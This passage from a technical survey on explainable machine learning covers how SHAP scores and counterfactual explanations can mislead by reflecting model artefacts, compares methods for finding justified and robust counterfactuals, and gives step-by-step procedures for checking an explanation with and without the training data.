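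Chen and colleagues tested this purpose with gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that ignores most features, and ranked the genes by average SHAP score. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP, the reverse of the loan result. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and conditional SHAP spreads the credit to the others. Interventional SHAP also did better when they replaced the lasso with a model that shares weight among correlated genes. The experiment concerns correlation, so it does not show that conditional SHAP protects against memorised noise.

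A scientist also needs to know how much the data support each part of a result. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict Portuguese students' maths grades, then estimated the expected maths grade for each grade in Portuguese. Their confidence intervals allowed for differences between models fitted to different samples. The intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on a scale from 0 to 20, and wide outside that range, where there were few students. The intervals are valid only if the learning algorithm is right on average, which nobody can check. They would not reflect an error that recurs in every fitted model, such as the naive Bayes model's approval of the lowest earners.

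Even a perfect model can mislead a scientist. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, one feature equals the target minus a second feature that is unrelated to the target. Suppose a laboratory reading equals a patient's true level of some substance minus the instrument's offset, and all three average 0. The best model adds the offset back to the reading to recover the true level. For a patient with a true level of 1, an offset of 3 and a reading of −2, interventional SHAP gives the offset a score of +3 and the reading a score of −2. The offset gets the larger score, although it has nothing to do with the patient. These scores are faithful to the model, and the model has no artefacts, but a reader would be wrong to take the offset for a sign of illness.

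### Artefact counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The same formula can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben disagrees and identifies two differences:

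- **Correctness.** The predicted class of an adversarial example must differ from its true label, whereas the classifier may be right or wrong about a counterfactual.
- **Closeness.** A counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

Freiesleben supports the first difference by imagining an image classifier that correctly classifies every image that has a true label. A search could still start from a 3 and find the closest image classified as a 9, but that image would really be a 9. The classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same.

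The closeness requirement favours the view that explanations should describe the model. In the five-point example, the nearest red input lies in the unsupported corner, so the justified alternative, which is 0.05 further away, is not strictly a counterfactual. Freiesleben requires closeness because a more distant input may include changes that made no difference to the decision. If such an input also changed an applicant's gender, the applicant might wrongly conclude that gender affected the decision.

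An artefact counterfactual is not always an adversarial example. Suppose the model approves an applicant with a new job and an income of £45,000. If the applicant would default, the approval is an error, and the counterfactual is adversarial if it is close enough to the original application. If the applicant would repay, the model is right by luck, and the counterfactual is unjustified but not adversarial. Some inputs, such as a law student whose race is coded as 0.3, have no true label, so they cannot be adversarial under Freiesleben's definition.

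Adversarial examples can also be justified. In a preliminary MNIST experiment, Laugel altered 1,000 digits with the fast gradient sign method, which lightens or darkens each pixel according to the direction of the network's slope at that pixel. All 1,000 were justified, because a straight line joined each one to a training example of the wrongly predicted digit. This test is stricter than the definition requires, since the definition allows the path to bend.

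Suppose the network classifies a slightly altered 3 as a 5, although a person would still read it as a 3. Somewhere along the line from a real 5 to this image, the picture stops looking like a 5, but the network's prediction does not change. The network has put its boundary in the wrong place without creating an isolated region, and a test of connectedness cannot detect that kind of error.

Laugel concludes that justification is not sufficient for a relevant counterfactual explanation. The applicant who would repay shows that it is not necessary for a correct prediction either. Connectedness therefore shows only that the model places the counterfactual in the same region as a known case, not that the counterfactual belongs to its predicted class. The experiment used one network, one dataset and one method of attack, so it does not establish how often justified counterfactuals are wrong in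 data with few features, where isolated regions may be a more common problem.

### When "misleading" is the right word

An explanation that misstates the model's output is inaccurate. An accurate explanation is still misleading when the reader draws a conclusion about the data that is supported only by the model's output. Suppose an explanation correctly reports that the model would approve the applicant at £45,000, but the records contain no similar people with that income. An applicant who concludes that the bank has lent to such people is misled, while a developer who goes on to check the records is not.

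This condition covers noise islands only if it is read slightly more broadly. If a clerk approved an applicant by mistake, the records do contain a similar applicant, but a reader who infers a pattern is still misled, because a single wrong record does not support one.

People seem to draw conclusions about the world from explanations of a model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. Some participants learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. Others also saw counterfactuals, including one in which owning an office plant would have raised the prediction to at least £30,000. Those who saw the counterfactuals recommended most of the changes more strongly than those who saw only the prediction, even though they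 did not consider the factors better predictors of salary.

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which are not necessarily causes. With the note, people who saw counterfactuals no longer recommended the changes significantly more strongly than people who saw only the prediction. The AI system was imaginary, and the experiments concerned beliefs about causes, not about support in the data. Such a note would also overstate what an artefact shows, since an approval in a region without training data may not reflect even a correlation.

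## Checking an explanation and reducing the risk

Practitioners can try to avoid misleading explanations by changing the classifier, changing the explanation method, or testing the explanation afterwards. Some of these steps can guarantee that a counterfactual is justified, but none can guarantee that its predicted class is correct, because justification is defined using the training labels, which may be wrong.

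### Limiting the model

Limiting tree depth gives a forest fewer cells, and widening a Gaussian kernel shrinks the region where the bias term determines the prediction. Penalizing large weights makes it harder for a model to reproduce individual labels, as does early stopping, which ends training once the error on held-out data stops falling. These last two methods should therefore help mainly against noise islands. Laugel's experiments with tree depth and γ, and the results with dropout, also suggest that limiting a model helps, but they do not show that it removes every pocket.

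A depth limit would not help in the five-point example, because Trees A and B produce the red corner with only one split each. A single tree fitted to all five examples does better. Its first split can fall at 0.3 or 0.65 on either feature. These four splits separate the colours equally well, so the algorithm may start with any of them.

- If it splits at *x*₁ = 0.3, the examples on the right are red at *x*₂ = 0.1 and blue at 0.5 and 0.8. A second split at *x*₂ = 0.3 separates them, and everything above it is blue.
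- If it splits at *x*₁ = 0.65, the examples on the right are red at *x*₂ = 0.1 and blue at 0.5. The second split is again at *x*₂ = 0.3, with blue above it.
- If it starts with *x*₂, the same reasoning applies with the features swapped, because the example is symmetrical.

The corner is blue in every case and shares a leaf with at least one blue example. However, a single tree usually predicts less well than a forest and can change a lot from one sample to the next, as Trees A, B and C do.

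Growing more trees would also remove this pocket. Suppose each tree considers both features and always takes the split that best separates the colours. Between 33% and 44% of the possible bootstrap samples then produce a tree that predicts red in the corner, depending on how the algorithm breaks ties, so a very large forest would vote blue there. Adding trees removes pockets that come from an unlucky draw of a few trees, but Laugel and colleagues still found unjustified regions in forests of 200 trees.

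*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with a simple model and accepting a more complex one only if it predicts new data meaningfully better. It suggests generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, as an intermediate step. These models are easier to read, but they can still have pockets, as AdaBoost can when it adds up single-split trees.

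### Why good test accuracy does not rule out pockets

Suppose one applicant in 10,000 falls into a pocket. A test set of 1,000 applicants has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contained one and the model misclassified it, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Cross-validation has the same weakness, so choosing the settings with the best accuracy does little to prevent pockets.

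A test set also covers very little of the input space. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted a million or more cells in small forests. A test set of 1,000 records can reach at most 1,000 of those cells, while a counterfactual search can end in any of them.

### Searching only where there are data

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's method, LIRE (LIve REgion search), looks for counterfactuals only in cells that contain a record. It passes each record through the forest, lists the cells the records reach, and returns the closest point in a listed cell of the wanted class. In the five-point example, it would skip the empty corner and return the point 0.20 to the left of *x*.

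LIRE does not quite guarantee that its counterfactuals are justified. It takes records from the training, validation and test sets and labels each cell with the forest's prediction, which may differ from the record's true label. Keeping only cells that contain a correctly classified training example would guarantee justification, because a straight line inside the cell would connect the counterfactual to that example, as in a leaf of a single tree. However, this filter would still keep noise islands.

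The restriction makes the search faster, but the counterfactuals it finds tend to require larger changes to the input. *Counterfactual Maps* compares LIRE with an exact search on five datasets and finds that LIRE's counterfactuals were on average 1.1 to 3.4 times as far from the input. Some of that extra distance is not needed for justification, because LIRE also rejects empty cells that connect to data through their neighbours.

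Before its exact search, *Counterfactual Maps* converts the forest into a complete list of labelled boxes, and the user can delete implausible ones. For forests of 100 shallow trees, this preparation took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes. A program could also use such a list to test justification exactly, by grouping boxes of the same class that share a face and checking each group for a correctly classified training example. Local Risk Assessment can only estimate these connections by sampling.

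### Following a path through the data

*FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations; Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) uses four steps to look for a counterfactual that a person could reach through a series of realistic intermediate states.

1. Connect each pair of records that lie within a chosen distance of each other, leaving out impossible changes such as a fall in age.
2. Give each connection a cost, which is its length multiplied by a factor that rises as the data become sparser. With the factor −log *p*, where *p* is the estimated density halfway along, a step at a density of 0.05 costs over four times as much as one of equal length at 0.5.
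3. Select the records that the model puts in the wanted class with enough confidence and that have enough other records around them.
4. Return the selected record with the cheapest path from *x*.

Unlike the path in the definition of justification, FACE's path starts at *x*, so it has to cross the decision boundary. It may also jump over a strip of another class between two records. Justification depends on the record at the end of the path. If that record is a correctly classified training example, it justifies itself. FACE checks only the record's predicted class, so the guarantee requires the third step to check that the prediction is correct too.

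The evidence for FACE is mostly illustrative. On an artificial dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that strict settings returned no counterfactual, looser ones returned a good one, and still looser ones returned a bad one. The method also scales poorly to large datasets. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes that one implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so the paper's experiments used only a sample. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) takes a related approach, using a probability model of the data to set the penalty for each part of the path.

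### Searching with a generative model

Other methods use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each record into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. The search changes the compressed numbers and converts the result back into a record. *CF-OPT* (2024) describes the records the autoencoder can produce as approximating the area where real data lie.

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* introduced a version called C-CHVAE, which samples in widening shells around the compressed form of *x*. If it leaves the range of the training data without finding a change of class, it reports that no counterfactual consistent with the data exists. That can be more useful than a counterfactual in a region without data. REVISE, which Altmeyer and colleagues used for comparison, follows the slope of the model's output through the compressed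 space instead of sampling.

These methods make justification more likely but cannot guarantee it. The autoencoder learns what records look like but not where the classifier's boundary is, and it can produce a plausible combination of features that no training example has. The methods also have practical drawbacks. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) shows that a small change in the compressed numbers may alter many features of the record. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that C-CHVAE fails on some tasks where features a person can change depend strongly on features they cannot change.

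### Returning a range instead of a point

*Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) replaces the single counterfactual with a rule, such as "a salary of 40,000 to 50,000 and a working week of 35 to 50 hours". The method searches for ranges in which the desired prediction is very likely and gives priority to those containing the most data from comparable cases.

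In the loan example, the range from £44,000 to £47,000 contains no comparable applicants, so the method should favour another range if one exists. The applicant would also learn from a range that approval stops at £47,000, which the figure of £45,000 does not show. The rules hold with high probability and involve no test of connectedness, so they too only make justification more likely.

### Models that can abstain

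A cautious random forest returns both classes when its evidence is weak. *Counterfactual Explanations for Cautious Random Forests* (Zhang, Quost and Masson, 2026) uses a version in which each leaf gives the probability of red as a range. For a leaf with *N* training records, *n* of them red, the range runs from *n*/(*N* + 2) to (*n* + 2)/(*N* + 2). If the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, the tree does not select a single class. The forest returns a single class only if trees with more than half of the total weight select it.

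With one red record in a leaf, the range runs from 0.33 to 1. If we count each record once, neither Tree A nor Tree B would pick a single class in the empty corner of the five-point example, and the forest would return both classes. But the forest would also return both classes at the two red training examples, where there is just as little evidence.

The problem returns when leaves are larger. Suppose each of the five positions held ten identical records and the trees stayed the same. The range for a red leaf would run from 0.83 to 1, Trees A and B would predict red, and the forest would confidently predict red in a corner that still had no records. This happens because the method counts the records in each tree's leaf, not in the cell where the leaves overlap. Abstention therefore protects against small leaves but not against every empty region, much as a high vote share failed to protect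 HCLS.

Zhang and colleagues also screen counterfactuals with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. To explain a case on which the forest abstained, they find the smallest change that makes it predict a single class. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, 98% of their counterfactuals passed the outlier test, compared with 99.8% for LIRE, but theirs were closer to the original cases, at an average distance of 1.54 compared with 6.99. Their method took about 5.5 seconds to find each counterfactual, while LIRE took less than a hundredth of a second. The outlier test measures density, so passing it does not guarantee that a counterfactual is justified either.

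### Refitting the model

Someone with an explanation can test whether a path connects it to a training example, as Laugel's Vulnerability Evaluation does. They can also refit the model and check whether the explanation still holds. A counterfactual holds if the new models still put it in the same class.

In the five-point example, one can refit the three-tree forest on new bootstrap samples. Between 25% and 41% of the new forests predict red at the counterfactual in the corner, again depending on ties, compared with about 75% at the justified counterfactual on the left. The justified counterfactual is therefore more robust to refitting, though a single refit could easily mislead.

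In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals with several methods, and checked each counterfactual on 200 altered versions of its network. Some versions were trained on resampled, enlarged, reduced or partly relabelled data. Others had a new random starting point, different training settings, a different architecture or slightly altered weights.

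The table shows the share of altered networks that kept the counterfactual's class, with the average distance from the original case in brackets. The nearest-neighbour method returns an existing record. BetaRCE accepts a candidate only if tests on 32 refitted models give 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models would give it the same class. RobX adds random noise to a candidate and requires the model's output to stay high and steady. If the output fails this test, RobX moves the candidate towards a training record that passes.

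| Dataset | Wachter's method | Nearest neighbour | BetaRCE | RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 68% (1.16) | 95% (1.55) | 97% (1.86) | 99.9% (1.92) |
| Diabetes | 59% (0.45) | 86% (1.20) | 99% (1.13) | 100% (1.36) |
| Wine quality | 60% (0.31) | 82% (0.72) | 97% (0.53) | 99.9% (0.80) |
| Home-equity credit | 52% (0.44) | 83% (0.86) | 98% (0.92) | 100% (0.96) |

Kostrzewa and Zięba used early stopping, but counterfactuals from Wachter's method still failed on a third to a half of the altered networks. Greater distance from the original input helped counterfactuals remain valid, but it was not the only factor. On the wine data, BetaRCE's counterfactuals were closer to the original input than the nearest-neighbour ones, yet they remained valid more often.

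Whether a counterfactual remains valid also depends heavily on how the model changes. One method, APΔS, gives a probabilistic guarantee against small changes in a network's weights. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a new random starting point. Small weight changes altered about 1% of the networks' predictions on test data, compared with 5% for refitting on a bootstrap sample. A guarantee against small weight changes therefore gives little assurance that a counterfactual will remain valid after an ordinary refit.

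For forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Forel and colleagues that gives a probabilistic guarantee over the randomness of retraining. Neither this guarantee nor the survival rates above show that a counterfactual is justified. Kostrzewa and Zięba also did not measure whether their counterfactuals were plausible.

### Why a refit can give the wrong answer

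A real pattern can disappear when the classifier is refitted if few records support it. If only one correct record supports a region, a nearest-neighbour classifier will often lose the region when a bootstrap sample leaves that record out. The justified counterfactual in the five-point example failed in a quarter of refits for a similar reason.

A counterfactual can also fail because it barely crosses a well-supported boundary. Suppose the evidence supports an income threshold of about £32,000, but refitted models place it anywhere from £31,500 to £32,500. Advice to earn £32,010 would fail in about half of those models, even though the pattern is real. This probably explains many failures of Wachter's method, which looks for the smallest possible change.

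An artefact can persist across refits if its cause is present in each one. The naive Bayes model, for example, would still approve the lowest earners on most bootstrap samples. The narrow-kernel machine trained on 60 blue and 40 red examples classifies every input far from the training data as blue because of its bias term. Blue would remain the larger class in about 97% of bootstrap samples, so these predictions would nearly always stay the same.

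A noise island is just as hard to detect by refitting. A bootstrap sample is as likely to include a mistaken approval as a correct one, and a refit that changes only the random starting point always includes the mistaken approval. Refitting measures how much a prediction depends on the particular sample and on chance in training. Someone still has to check the records to find out whether the labels are right.

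### Comparing equally accurate models

Refitting usually keeps the same learning algorithm, so it can repeat that algorithm's mistakes. A forest, a boosted ensemble and a neural network with similar test accuracy classify points differently in regions without training data. If they disagree about a counterfactual, the data probably do not determine its class. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all of them could reproduce the same wrong label.

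Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, build this comparison into the search. They consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose training loss is within a tolerance ε of the best one. For a linear model with fitted weights *θ*, they approximate the set and require a counterfactual *x* to satisfy

*θ*·*x* − √(2ε · *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*) ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the score needed for the wanted class. The matrix *H* records how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. The left-hand side is the lowest score that any model in the approximated set gives to *x*.

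The deduction is largest for inputs that rely on weights the data determine poorly. Suppose ε is 0.01 and *H* is 100 for one feature and 1 for another, with no interaction between them. An input with a value of 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second loses about 0.014 from its score. If the values are swapped, it loses about 0.14, because the data determine the second weight much less precisely.

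For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer. Their guarantee therefore does not cover networks that learned different internal features, and an artefact from the earlier layers could remain. They also offer a version that takes its counterfactuals from the training set.

The Rashomon set also helps predict which models a future refit could produce. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if *K* of *n* records change, any model within ε of the best error rate on the old data is within ε + 2*K*/*n* of the best on the new data. With 10 changes among 1,000 records, a model within one percentage point of the best stays within three. A bank that refits its model after small changes to its data could therefore end up with any of many models that were already nearly as good.

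### Varying the neighbourhood

For a surrogate, the equivalent check is to repeat the fit at several widths. In the five-point example, the slope for *x*₁ varies widely with the width, which is a reason not to rely on any one value. But the slope never turns negative, so a reader who checked only its sign would miss the artefact. Refitting the forest is a better test here, because forests with a blue corner give a negative slope at the larger widths.

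In *BoXoR-C*, Maratea and Lugubre compare explanations across neighbouring cases. They group similar cases near the decision boundary, find a counterfactual for each, and record which features reverse the change of class when restored to their original values. They mark a group as unreliable if its cases depend on different features. This can expose an erratic boundary, but it could miss a large overfitted region where neighbouring cases all get the same unsupported advice.

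### A procedure with the training data

For someone who holds one explanation, the training data and the means to refit the model, the checks are most useful in this order:

1. **Compare training and test performance.** If the model predicts new cases no better than a simple guess, its explanations describe memorised noise, and the remaining checks are unnecessary.
2. **Look at the nearest records.** For a counterfactual, find the closest correctly classified training examples of its class. Count how many are similar to it in every important respect, and check their labels against the original documents where possible.
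3. **Test for a path.** Try a straight line from the counterfactual to each of those examples, then a wider search if every line crosses the boundary. A successful path may still be very narrow or lead to a single odd record.
4. **Refit the model on about 100 bootstrap samples.** Record how often the counterfactual keeps its class, or how much the attribution scores vary. Do the same for a well-supported case about as far from the boundary, since a survival rate means little without a comparison.
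5. **Fit other types of model with similar test accuracy.** Disagreement calls for caution even if the original model passed the refits.
6. **Vary the explainer's settings.** Change the width for LIME, the background sample for SHAP and the noise for SmoothGrad. Repeat each setting several times, so that random variation does not look like an effect of the setting.
7. **Replace the explanation if it fails.** For a counterfactual, search again among cells or records that contain a correctly classified training example, and report the extra distance. For an attribution, report the range of scores rather than a single ranking.

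### A procedure without the training data

An outsider who can only query the model cannot establish justification, because the answers can be the same with or without supporting records. The outsider can still find some warning signs:

1. **Check whether the case could exist.** Look for impossible values first, then for unlikely combinations of ordinary ones.
2. **Continue past the counterfactual.** If the model approves £45,000, try £46,000, £48,000 and £50,000. A return to refusal shows that the figure is not a threshold.
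3. **Make small changes to the other features.** If the approval disappears when the loan changes by £50, the region is very small. A large pocket would pass this test.
4. **Explain several similar cases, and repeat each explanation.** Large differences suggest an erratic model or an unstable explainer.
5. **Ask the model's owner for the missing evidence.** The most useful facts are how many similar people received the predicted decision, whether the advice survived refitting, and when the bank will next replace the model.
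6. **Without those answers, rely on the explanation only for the current model.** An applicant who can meet the £45,000 condition immediately may still benefit from it, but one who needs a year to do so should first ask the bank whether it will honour the advice.
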